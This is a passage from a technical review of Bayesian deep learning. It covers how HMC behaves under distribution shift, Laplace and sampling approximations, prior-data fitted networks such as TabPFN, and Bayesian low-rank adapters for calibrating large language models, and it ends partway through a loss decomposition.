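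With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10 it made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, though HMC still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

EmpCov did little for the convolutional MNIST network on brighter or foggy images. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a convolutional filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, so the researchers added a second prior that favours sums near zero. This prior helped greatly with brightness and fog, but not with Gaussian noise. EmpCov can also do harm, as in a test where ten added pixels revealed the class of every training image but not of the test images. Those pixels varied widely in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights, and a fully connected network's accuracy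 fell from 90.8% to 87.0%.

Wang and Aitchison left the prior alone and corrected the network's internal features at prediction time. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of test images and transforms the features in each layer so that their mean and covariance match those of the training images. For a single feature $h$, this amounts to

$$h\leftarrow m_{\text{train}}+\frac{s_{\text{train}}}{s_{\text{test}}}\,(h-m_{\text{test}}),$$

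where $m$ and $s$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. At the highest corruption strength, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points and an ensemble's by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally. The much larger gain for HMC fits the idea that unusual features were doing the damage. However, the method needs a batch of similarly corrupted images, so it can't correct one odd image that arrives by itself.

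### Is exact inference safest on unfamiliar inputs?

The usual argument for Bayesian averaging is that it makes a model cautious where the data give no guidance. In the pixel example, the data contain no information about $w$. Bayes' rule works correctly, but the prior is at fault because it lets a corner pixel influence the prediction as strongly as a central one. Few people who work with images of digits would agree with that assumption if it were stated explicitly. The problem still matters to someone using the network, because an ordinary test set would not have exposed it, since the choice of prior had barely affected results on familiar images.

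Ordinary training with weight decay rests on the opposite assumption, that anything constant in the training data is irrelevant. This works well for the borders of images but would work badly for a warning light that happened to stay off throughout the training data. If the light came on, a network at the posterior's peak would ignore it and stay just as confident, whereas averaging over the standard prior would make the prediction less certain. EmpCov removes most of that added uncertainty. Which behaviour is safer depends on what the constant input means, which the training data can't show.

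The argument about undetermined weights concerns the exact posterior, so it does not depend on sampling quality, even though the HMC chains' disagreement on corrupted images suggests that they sampled imperfectly. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, also avoided sampling by studying infinitely wide networks. For common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect the process that had generated the data, and HMC on finite networks gave consistent results. Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in small regression networks tested on a range of inputs missing from the training data. Sampling some of the weights with HMC improved predictions there, but sampling more eventually made them worse.

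*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks (2021)* argues that generalising well conflicts with being uncertain far from the data. For example, a model that assumes a straight line can extrapolate accurately if the assumption is right. But once the data determine the line precisely, the model is confident far beyond them, whether or not the assumption holds there.

Later results are more favourable in some settings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from single networks. This is compatible with HMC's poor accuracy on very small training sets, because disagreement between sampled networks can make classification worse and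 still help identify unfamiliar images. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared methods on small regression problems. HMC with rectified linear units predicted more robustly than the alternatives in regions without data, but required the most computation. With a different activation function, HMC's errors in wide networks were much larger than those of mean-field networks with rectified units.

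*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts (2025)* changes the prior more radically by making it depend on the input the model is predicting on, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. The method, VIDS, had better accuracy and calibration under shift than existing methods on real and synthetic data. Unlike a fixed prior, it requires inputs from a shifted distribution as well as the training data for fitting.

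## Cheaper routes to the posterior, 2021 to 2026

Few users had enough computing power for the HMC reference runs. Modern Laplace methods and a new generation of samplers need less computation because they start from networks already trained in the ordinary way. The Laplace methods fit a Gaussian around such a network, and the samplers start their chains there. Prior-data fitted networks learn to output the posterior predictive directly, without computing a posterior over weights.

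### Laplace after ordinary training

MacKay's Laplace approximation needs only a trained network and the curvature of its training objective, so one can apply it to a network whose designers never thought about Bayes. The curvature is the difficulty. In a large network, the Hessian often has directions along which the objective curves downwards, and a Gaussian fitted to it would have negative variances. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\alpha$, the inverse covariance becomes

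$$A=\alpha I+\sum_{n}J_n^{T}\Lambda_nJ_n ,$$

where $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $n$ with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For a Gaussian likelihood, $\Lambda_n$ is one over the noise variance. The matrix ignores the curvature of the outputs themselves, so for the usual losses every variance comes out positive.

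The full matrix is still far too large for a modern network. Factored methods use the fact that the gradient for a layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs. They average each vector's outer product with itself, which gives two much smaller matrices, and treat the layer's block of $A$ as the Kronecker product of the two. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each small matrix has only a million entries. Inverting the block then only requires inverting the two small matrices. Last-layer methods treat every weight before the final layer as fixed. With 512 features and ten classes, that leaves 5,120 uncertain weights, few enough for a full matrix, but these methods ignore uncertainty about the features.

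*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) promoted the Laplace approximation as "effortless" Bayesian deep learning. Software has since made the method easier to try. For example, the open-source package *laplax* (2025) adds Laplace approximations to networks written in the JAX framework.

### Why sampling the Gaussian underfits

Running the network with weights drawn from the Gaussian often fits even the training data badly. The earlier example of a network whose output is the product of two weights, $uv$, shows why. Its only observation was an output of 1 with a noise level of 0.1. The Gauss–Newton matrix gives a Gaussian centred at $u=v=0.995$, with a standard deviation of 1 along the direction in which $u$ rises and $v$ falls, so many draws fall off the curved ridge of good solutions. The product averages 0.49 over all draws, five noise levels below the observation.

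The remedy is to replace the network with its straight-line approximation around the trained weights $\theta^*$, as MacKay did for his error bars:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

In the example, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the linearised output at 0.99. Averaging over the same Gaussian gives a prediction of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which fits the observation well. The linearised network is linear in the weights but not in the input, so it can still describe complicated data. It is also preferable in principle because the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of its objective, so anyone who uses that matrix has already implicitly linearised the network.

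*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer et al., 2020) compared the two kinds of prediction on small classification tasks. The table gives the test loss on five of them (lower is better).

| Task | Trained network | Laplace, sampled | Laplace, linearised | Linearised, independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
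| Glass | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Vehicle | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Digits | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Linearising helped on all eight tasks, the five in the table and three others. But compared with the trained network alone, the linearised version was better on three tasks, equal on one and worse on four. Linearising repairs the damage done by sampling, but does not reliably improve on ordinary training. Ignoring the correlations between weights made the linearised version worse on all five tasks in the table.

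### Varying only what the data leave free

On the digits, even the linearised Gaussian gave a much higher loss than the trained network, so its spread was still disturbing predictions that were already good. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, remove that spread by letting the weights vary only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Such directions exist whenever a network has more weights than training outputs. If $J$ stacks the derivatives for every training example, they are the directions $v$ with $Jv=0$. The approximate posterior is

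$$q(\theta)=\mathcal N\big(\theta^*,\ s^2(I-P)\big),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance and $P$ projects onto the directions spanned by the training gradients. This is the exact posterior for the linearised network if the data contain no noise and the trained network fits them perfectly. Each direction has either the full prior variance or none.

For a new input whose output has gradient $g$, the variance is $s^2\lVert(I-P)g\rVert^2$, where $(I-P)g$ is the part of $g$ that no linear combination of training gradients can reproduce. In the earlier example of two weights that affect the training outputs only through their sum, with $s=1$, the variance is 0 for an output equal to the sum, 2 for one equal to the difference, and 0.5 for one equal to the first weight.

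Computing $P$ directly means inverting a matrix with a row for every training output, which for 50,000 images and ten classes would have 250 billion entries. Miani and his co-authors use alternating projections instead. They draw a random vector, remove its component along the gradients of one batch, then repeat this for each batch, cycling through the data many times. Each removal brings back a little of what earlier ones took out, but the error shrinks with every round. With two training gradients at an angle of 45 degrees, the error halves each round, but at 10 degrees it shrinks by only 3%, so near-duplicate examples slow the method down. For a heavily overparameterised network, a round takes about as much computation as an epoch of training.

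In tests on four image collections, the method barely changed the trained network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the network had an accuracy of 89.4% and an NLL of 0.422 with or without it. A Laplace approximation with independent weights lowered the accuracy to 87.2% and raised the NLL to 0.465, and on pictures of clothing it raised the NLL from 0.325 to 0.922. The new method therefore avoided underfitting but did not improve calibration on familiar images. Last-layer Laplace had a slightly better NLL on CIFAR-10, at 0.406.

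The published calibration errors are hard to interpret. One is an ECE of 0.787 on handwritten digits, for a network with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 97.7%. Under the usual definition, the ECE of such a network can't exceed about 0.04.

A version that needs less computation for networks with many outputs fixes the loss on each training example instead of every output. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, with 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 2.64. Fixing the loss constrains only one combination of the ten outputs, leaving nine independent combinations free to vary.

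The method's variance should be more useful on unfamiliar inputs, where the trained network gives no warning. To compute it for large networks, Miani, Lorenzo Beretta and Søren Hauberg find the few directions that the training data constrain most strongly and store them in compressed form. They limited each method in their comparison to storing three vectors, each as long as the network's list of weights. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, their method had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.67 for linearised Laplace and 0.46 for a deep ensemble. On a 200-million-weight ImageNet classifier, it beat linearised Laplace on seven of eight classes held out from training, with scores between 0.37 and 0.83.

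These results are uneven. A small network trained on digits scored 0.26 when shown clothing, far worse than chance, while the ensemble scored 0.94. On house numbers, the ensemble scored 0.46, far below the 0.79 to 0.85 that ensembles reached in the HMC comparisons, probably because the strict memory limit and the small network made it look weaker than it usually is.

The directions this method leaves free are the same kind that made HMC fail on corrupted images. Linearising limits the harm because the linearised network's average output before the softmax always equals the trained network's, so unfamiliar features can widen the error bars but can't shift that average.

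### Samplers that start from trained networks

A Gaussian remains straight even when the ridge of good solutions is curved. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, follow the curve. They make many copies of a trained network and give each one a random direction. Each copy takes a small step in its direction, then a few steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down, and repeats. In the product example, a step to $u=1.5$ and $v=0.5$ lowers the output to 0.75, and gradient descent returns the weights to the ridge at about $u=1.55$ and $v=0.64$. The researchers then train a second network on the collected weights to generate more. They report better-calibrated uncertainty than with Gaussian approximations. But the procedure does not ensure that the copies visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so their spread depends partly on the number and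 size of the steps.

Microcanonical Langevin sampling, developed by Jakob Robnik and Uros Seljak, does have such a rule. HMC's puck speeds up as it goes downhill and slows as it climbs. The microcanonical sampler moves at a constant speed, and the gradient only turns it. With $k$ weights, a direction $r$ of length 1, and $M(\theta)$ again standing for minus the log posterior, the motion is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-\frac{1}{k-1}\,(I-rr^{T})\,\nabla M(\theta).$$

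The factor $I-rr^{T}$ removes the part of the gradient along the direction of travel, which would change the speed. The factor $1/(k-1)$ scales the turning so that the posterior is the stationary distribution. After each step, the sampler adds a little noise to $r$ and rescales it to length 1, so that the sampler doesn't keep following one path.

For example, the Gaussian over 1,000 weights has most of its probability in a thin shell about 32 units from the centre, where the gradient has length 32. If a sampler there is moving at right angles to the gradient, the formula bends its path into a curve with a radius of 999/32, or about 31 units, so it follows the shell. At 40 units from the centre, the stronger gradient shortens the radius to 25, which brings the sampler back in, while at 25 units the radius is 40 and the sampler drifts outwards.

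The constant speed also helps with minibatches, because noisy gradients can change the direction of travel but can't keep adding energy as they do in HMC. Noise that is stronger in some directions than others, or steps that are too large, can still bias the sampler.

A Bayesian deep ensemble starts a sampling chain from each of several separately trained networks, then averages the predictions of all the samples. The networks begin from different random weights, as in an ordinary deep ensemble, so they reach different peaks of the posterior. The samples then cover the area around each peak, as in MultiSWAG. No chain has to find a good region from random weights or travel between peaks, which were the slowest parts of older methods. But each chain usually gets equal weight in the average, so the peaks are still weighted incorrectly, as in an ordinary ensemble.

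### The case for sampling now

Sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as training. Sommer and Rügamer argue that these developments have made it much faster, and report that it now takes roughly as long as training the networks it starts from. On a small task, predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, an ordinary ensemble needed 35 networks to match the log-likelihood of one chain with 1,000 samples, and took longer to run.

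For larger networks they collect results from several papers. The NLL is per test image.

| Network and images | Weights | Compared with | NLL, comparison | NLL, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Weight averaging | 0.56 | 0.31 |

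Sampling raised accuracy from 90% to 91% in the first case and left it at 77% in the second. In the third, it cut calibration error, measured by a metric similar to the ECE, from 0.014 to 0.005. This third comparison is weaker because weight averaging produces a single network from one training run.

The advantage is consistent, but each comparison was made within a particular set-up. In the IVON experiments described earlier, an ordinary ensemble of five reached an NLL of 0.198 on CIFAR-10, better than either sampled network in the table. So how a network is trained can matter more than whether it is sampled. The first two comparisons also come from Sommer's own group. Scores on familiar images don't measure how the samples behave under distribution shift, where HMC did worst.

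Sommer and Rügamer do not claim that their chains reach the true posterior. They write that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network with a realistic amount of computation, and that sampling therefore remains an approximation. They omit the acceptance test because it rejects most moves in high dimensions, and they argue that too few samples or a poor starting point usually causes larger errors than the finite step size does. The result is also hard to check. As in the HMC study, disagreement between the chains' weights is not very informative, and requiring their predictions to agree can favor chains that are too similar. Minibatch samplers also remain very sensitive to the batch size, step size and noise level.

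Sampling is now practical for training but often not for prediction, mainly because each prediction still requires running every sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a modern sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long to run as an ordinary one, even when ten processors share the work. Storage is less of a problem. A thousand samples of the 11-million-weight network take up about 45 gigabytes at standard precision, and they advise keeping nearly all of them and compressing the collection later into a smaller, more informative set. This would also make prediction faster, but they treat compression as a central unsolved problem.

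### Learning the posterior predictive

Prior-data fitted networks, introduced by Samuel Müller and colleagues in 2021, move almost all the computation to a single training run that many users can share. The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on millions of synthetic tasks. For each task, a random data-generating process is drawn from a prior and used to create a table. Some of the answers are then hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the remaining rows. To apply TabPFN to real data, a user supplies the whole training table as input, and the network makes its predictions in a single pass with no further training.

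A coin shows why this amounts to Bayesian inference. Suppose each synthetic task is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the network sees three flips, all heads. Among the synthetic coins that start this way, the next flip is heads 80% of the time, so the network minimises its loss by answering 0.8. That is exactly the posterior predictive, although the network never computes a posterior for the coin. In general, for a network $q$ and the true posterior predictive $\pi$, the expected loss is

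$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y\mid x,D)]=\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi(y\mid x,D)]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,q)\big].$$

Training can change only the last term, which is zero when $q$ equals $\pi$.

The formula doesn't show how close a trained network gets to the true posterior predictive distribution. MCMC can't provide a reference for TabPFN's own prior, which consists of random causal graphs with hidden variables, because nobody can compute the likelihood. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) therefore built a prior that MCMC could handle. The data table for each task came from a small Bayesian neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and standard Gaussian weights. They trained versions of TabICLv2, an open model related to TabPFN, on 3.2 million of these tables. As a reference, they ran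 a Bayesian deep ensemble with 24 microcanonical chains on each test task, keeping 1,000 samples per chain.

With training sets of 4 to 4,096 examples, the fitted networks' average log-likelihood was very close to the reference's, but slightly worse. Most of the difference came from a few inputs near the boundary between the classes. With 1,024 or more examples, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it. The networks matched the reference less closely on individual inputs than on average. With 4,096 examples, the fitted network's prediction fell outside the range of the 24 chains' predictions for more than a third of inputs, though its predictions were well calibrated overall.

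The network's predictions matched the correct posterior predictive less well on unusual inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the test inputs by 1.5, 2 and 3. The correct posterior predictive is still well defined for these inputs because the prior on the weights doesn't depend on them. Whenever there were at least 64 examples, the gap between the two predictions grew with the factor. A prior-data fitted network learns to approximate Bayesian inference on the kinds of tables it was trained on, and may do so poorly on others. Real tables add a further error because they may not resemble any that the synthetic prior produces.

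### Averaging the fitted networks

A fitted network has its own weights, and ordinary training again picks a single setting of them. Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies on different synthetic data and found that the copies disagreed on a small share of real test cases. For a model with 2 million weights, increasing the number of synthetic tables beyond about 10,000 lowered the disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6%, while the error due to limited training data fell steadily. The researchers suspect that the remaining disagreement concerns cases that are rare under the prior and so hardly affect the training loss.

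They then compared three ways of averaging over the weights, using 30 real classification tasks with 1,000 rows. The table gives the relative improvement in log-likelihood, for ensembles over their average member and for IVON over its mean weights. The last column shows what sampling added to an ensemble.

| Weights | Deep ensemble | IVON, 64 draws | Sampling added to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
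| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 2.48% | 0.27% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 0.65% | 0.37% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.44% | 0.07% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 0.18% | 0.27% |

With 10,000 rows, more than the models had seen in training, ensembles still improved the log-likelihood by 1.8% to 2.8%, but IVON no longer helped. At full size, with 27.5 million weights, an ensemble of eight performed about as well as the official TabICLv2 model. Each member trained for 27.5% as many steps as the official model, so training them in parallel took 37% of the time, but the eight together used more than twice as many steps.

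Sandra Fortini and colleagues call it a "category error" to look for a fitted network's uncertainty in its weights. They argue that the weights describe the tool, while the user wants to know what the table leaves uncertain about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues answer that these are separate uncertainties and that both affect the prediction. Their results give this some support because averaging over the weights helps, but it corrects for imperfect training more than for a lack of data. With unlimited synthetic tables, the true posterior over the weights would concentrate on the best settings, so the researchers had to choose an artificial sample size to keep it spread out.

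The gain from sampling was small here, unlike in the image results that Sommer and Rügamer collected, even though both also co-wrote this study and it used the same minibatch sampler as the first two image comparisons. One plausible reason is that training a network on a practically endless supply of tables leaves far fewer weights poorly determined around each peak than training an image classifier on 50,000 examples.

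## Bayesian methods for large language models, 2023 to 2026

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Each prediction is a classification among tens of thousands of classes, made by a far larger network than those in earlier experiments. A mean-field posterior over 8 billion weights needs 8 billion variances, and a deep ensemble requires repeating a training run that most developers can afford only once.

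Uncertainty is also harder to define, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. If a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but spreads its probability evenly over ten phrasings, the entropy is 2.3 nats even though every answer states the same fact. Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek families. The two best methods overall draw several answers from one model and measure how much they agree. Neither needs a posterior over weights, but both fail when the model gives the same false answer every time. Most Bayesian work on language models uses multiple-choice questions instead, where the answer is a single token and accuracy, ECE and NLL keep their usual meaning.

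### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, favours calibration because only the true probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report as evidence that large models are reasonably well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They also cite Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

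In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured next-token calibration in 45 public models with between 7 million and 72 billion weights. They left each model unchanged, fitted a correction to its probabilities on half of 96 recent texts, and measured how much it reduced the loss on the other half. Adjusting the probability of the top token helped most for Pythia-12B, where it cut the loss by 0.044%, or about 0.001 nats per token. A model that gave its top token a probability of 0.9 but was right 80% of the time would gain 0.044 nats per token from the same adjustment. More flexible corrections to the whole distribution cut the loss by less than 0.34%. These gains are lower bounds on the miscalibration, since a better correction might reduce the loss further.

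A language model that is well calibrated on running text may still be poorly calibrated when it answers questions. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3 model on Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions with two possible answers. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 51% and its NLL was 1.66, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each answer a probability of 50%.

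Fine-tuning on a small data set can raise accuracy but leave the model badly overconfident. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on the small version of Winogrande, the model reached 67% accuracy with an ECE of 0.31, so its average confidence was about 98%.

### Why the posterior goes on adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learning a small correction to it. The layer's output becomes

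$$h=W_0x+BAx .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, then $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. The adapters that Yang and colleagues used for Llama 2 had about 6 million weights in all.

A posterior over 6 million weights is no larger than those in earlier experiments on image classifiers. Yang and colleagues also argue that Bayesian averaging is more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining data are plentiful and leave less uncertainty about the weights, whereas a fine-tuning set may have only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning also takes much less computation, so it is more practical to use a method that needs extra computation.

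### Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA

Yang and colleagues' Laplace-LoRA trains the adapters as usual, then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. It treats $A$ and $B$ as separate layers and approximates the curvature for each as a Kronecker product of two matrices. One of these is 8 by 8, but the other is as large as $W_0$, so the method builds up a compressed version without forming the full matrix. It makes predictions with the linearised model and sets the prior variance by maximising the evidence, as MacKay did. Computing the curvature ten times during a run added about 10% to the training time.

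Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, object that a Gaussian fitted after training must use whatever weights ordinary training found. BLoB uses Bayes by Backprop to learn the means and variances together, but makes only $A$ random. LoRA starts with $B$ at zero so that the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Noise in $A$ therefore has no effect at first, whereas noise in $B$ would change the outputs from the first step.

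The entries of $A$ are independent, but the resulting weights of the full matrix are not:

$$W_{ij}=W_{0,ij}+\sum_kB_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

Suppose the rank is 1, the first two entries of $B$ are 2 and −1, and an entry of $A$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two corresponding full weights then have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, and always move in opposite directions. BLoB can therefore represent some of the correlations that a mean-field distribution over the full weights leaves out.

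*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random, but controls each through a much smaller random matrix $U$, which is 9 × 9 in the main tests. Learned matrices expand $U$ to full size, and the method then adds Gaussian noise. The distribution of $U$ is a Gaussian reshaped by an invertible function (a normalising flow). If $U$ were fixed and there were no noise, the method would reduce to ordinary LoRA. The method adds about 420,000 weights and 23% to the training time.

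All three groups fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same six question sets. The table gives results for two of these sets, the small Winogrande set and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions.

| Method | Winogrande accuracy | ECE | NLL | ARC accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.0% | 0.308 | 2.75 | 64.9% | 0.261 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 68.0% | 0.247 | 2.46 | 68.2% | 0.219 | 2.32 |
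| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 0.128 | 0.68 | 64.9% | 0.046 | 0.90 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 0.078 | 0.66 | 66.9% | 0.075 | 0.86 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 | 68.8% | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.79 | 68.9% | 0.092 | 0.77 |

The set-ups differ slightly. For example, the ensemble and BLoB used all the training data, while plain fine-tuning, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA held out a fifth of it for validation.

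Each Bayesian method improves greatly on plain fine-tuning, and so does temperature scaling. The average NLL over the six question sets was 1.42 for plain fine-tuning, 0.60 for temperature scaling and 0.57 for Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, therefore achieved 97% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement. Laplace-LoRA still had the lower NLL on all six sets and the lower ECE on five. Wang and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in their comparison. They found that BLoB's mean weights alone had an ECE of 0.206 on Winogrande, so training with noise and averaging over samples both contributed, much as they did with IVON.

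Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces the ECE by up to 84%, from 0.308 to 0.049 on small Winogrande. On that set, however, its NLL of 0.79 was worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both answers equal probability. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE on two of the six sets, including ARC-Challenge. The use of label smoothing to train Bayesian-LoRA also weakens the comparison with plain fine-tuning. Label smoothing itself discourages overconfidence, by moving a tenth of the target probability away from the labelled answer and spreading it over all the options. The ECE and NLL figures for plain fine-tuning are identical to those already published by Yang and colleagues, who mention no label smoothing.

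Bayesian-LoRA looked better in longer answers. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics and measured calibration on the worked solutions. The ECE was 0.122 with plain fine-tuning, 0.107 with temperature scaling, 0.071 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.058 with Bayesian-LoRA. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, temperature scaling made almost no difference, while Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE from 0.090 to 0.063. However, calibration along a worked solution doesn't directly measure how likely the final answer is to be right.

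Every method remained poorly calibrated under distribution shift. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on elementary science and tested it on law, its accuracy was about 37%. The ECE was 0.352 for plain fine-tuning, 0.227 for temperature scaling, 0.239 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.165 for Bayesian-LoRA. The law questions have four options, so assigning each a probability of 0.25 would give an NLL of 1.39. None of the methods achieved an NLL that low, although Bayesian-LoRA came close with 1.42.

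A posterior can also cover weights that the model already has. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. It fits a Laplace approximation to the second layer of each expert. On one Qwen model, this gave a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on five of six question sets.

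### When adapter posteriors are worth having

Samplawski and colleagues built a common test bed because they doubted that the usual question sets would reveal differences between the methods. Fine-tuning raised their Qwen3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the model had little new to learn, and a Bayesian adapter was mostly a compute-intensive way to recalibrate it. On a similar science set, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB at every model size they tried.

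It was also competitive with TFB, a method from *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024). TFB adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on a reference data set within a tolerance the user chooses. The spread therefore depends partly on that tolerance, whereas Bayes' rule would determine it from the prior and the data.

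Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on nested Winogrande sets of increasing size. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than plain fine-tuning when there were few training examples, but all the methods performed about equally when there were many. This is expected, since a large training set leaves little uncertainty about the adapter.

The strongest case for Bayesian adapters came from active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. The task was to match a plotted curve to its formula. Each method began with ten labelled examples and added ten more per round. The Bayesian methods chose examples on which their samples disagreed, and the others chose those with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower NLL than plain fine-tuning and temperature scaling. The best was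 ScalaBL, which some of the same researchers developed. It places a random vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices, giving $B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, so a rank-8 adapter has only eight variances to learn.

They also added increasing noise to medical images and asked a vision-language model questions about them. At the highest noise level, plain adapters still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while most of the Bayesian ones gave answers with much lower confidence. Temperature scaling was competitive here too, and it needs only one pass through the model per prediction, whereas the sampling methods needed ten. Laplace-LoRA adds little overhead in training and doesn't run the whole model repeatedly, but its memory use during prediction grew far faster with model size than any other method's.

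### Sampling one layer of Llama 3

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) sampled 218 million weights in the last attention layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, without low-rank adapters. They ran ten chains of stochastic gradient HMC in parallel on science textbooks and kept the last sample from each. They gave the model 100 scientific statements with the final word missing, first in English and then in Samoan, and tested whether its uncertainty could be used to tell the two languages apart.

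| Model | Uncertainty score | AUROC | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten samples | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten samples | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Separating epistemic from total uncertainty matters for text because a sentence can often end in several ways. If every sampled model divides its probability evenly between two synonyms, the total uncertainty is high but none of it is epistemic. In the experiment, averaging ten samples accounted for the rise from 0.80 to 0.90, and isolating the epistemic part accounted for the further rise to 0.95.

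The better detection came with worse predictions, since a loss of 4.40 instead of 4.20 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word was 18% lower. The comparison also leaves out an ensemble of ten ordinarily fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether sampling the posterior was necessary. Duffield and colleagues note that with large data sets, the noise that distinguishes their method from an ordinary ensemble becomes very small. Taking samples from one long chain did not help, probably because the chain stayed around a single peak. Samoan is also an easy case because a simple language detector could recognise it. Sommer and Rügamer nevertheless count the result in favour of sampling and recommend adapters as a test bed of manageable size.

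Duffield and colleagues also used adapter posteriors to reduce forgetting rather than to estimate uncertainty. They trained Llama 2 adapters on one book after another, using a simple Laplace posterior after each book as the prior for the next. The loss on earlier books stayed low, whereas with ordinary training it rose as the model learned later ones.

### Error that disagreement can't reveal

Sampled models can disagree only where they make different errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's error this leaves out. Let $\bar L$ be the average loss of an ensemble's members, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. Then

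$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}}-E)}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

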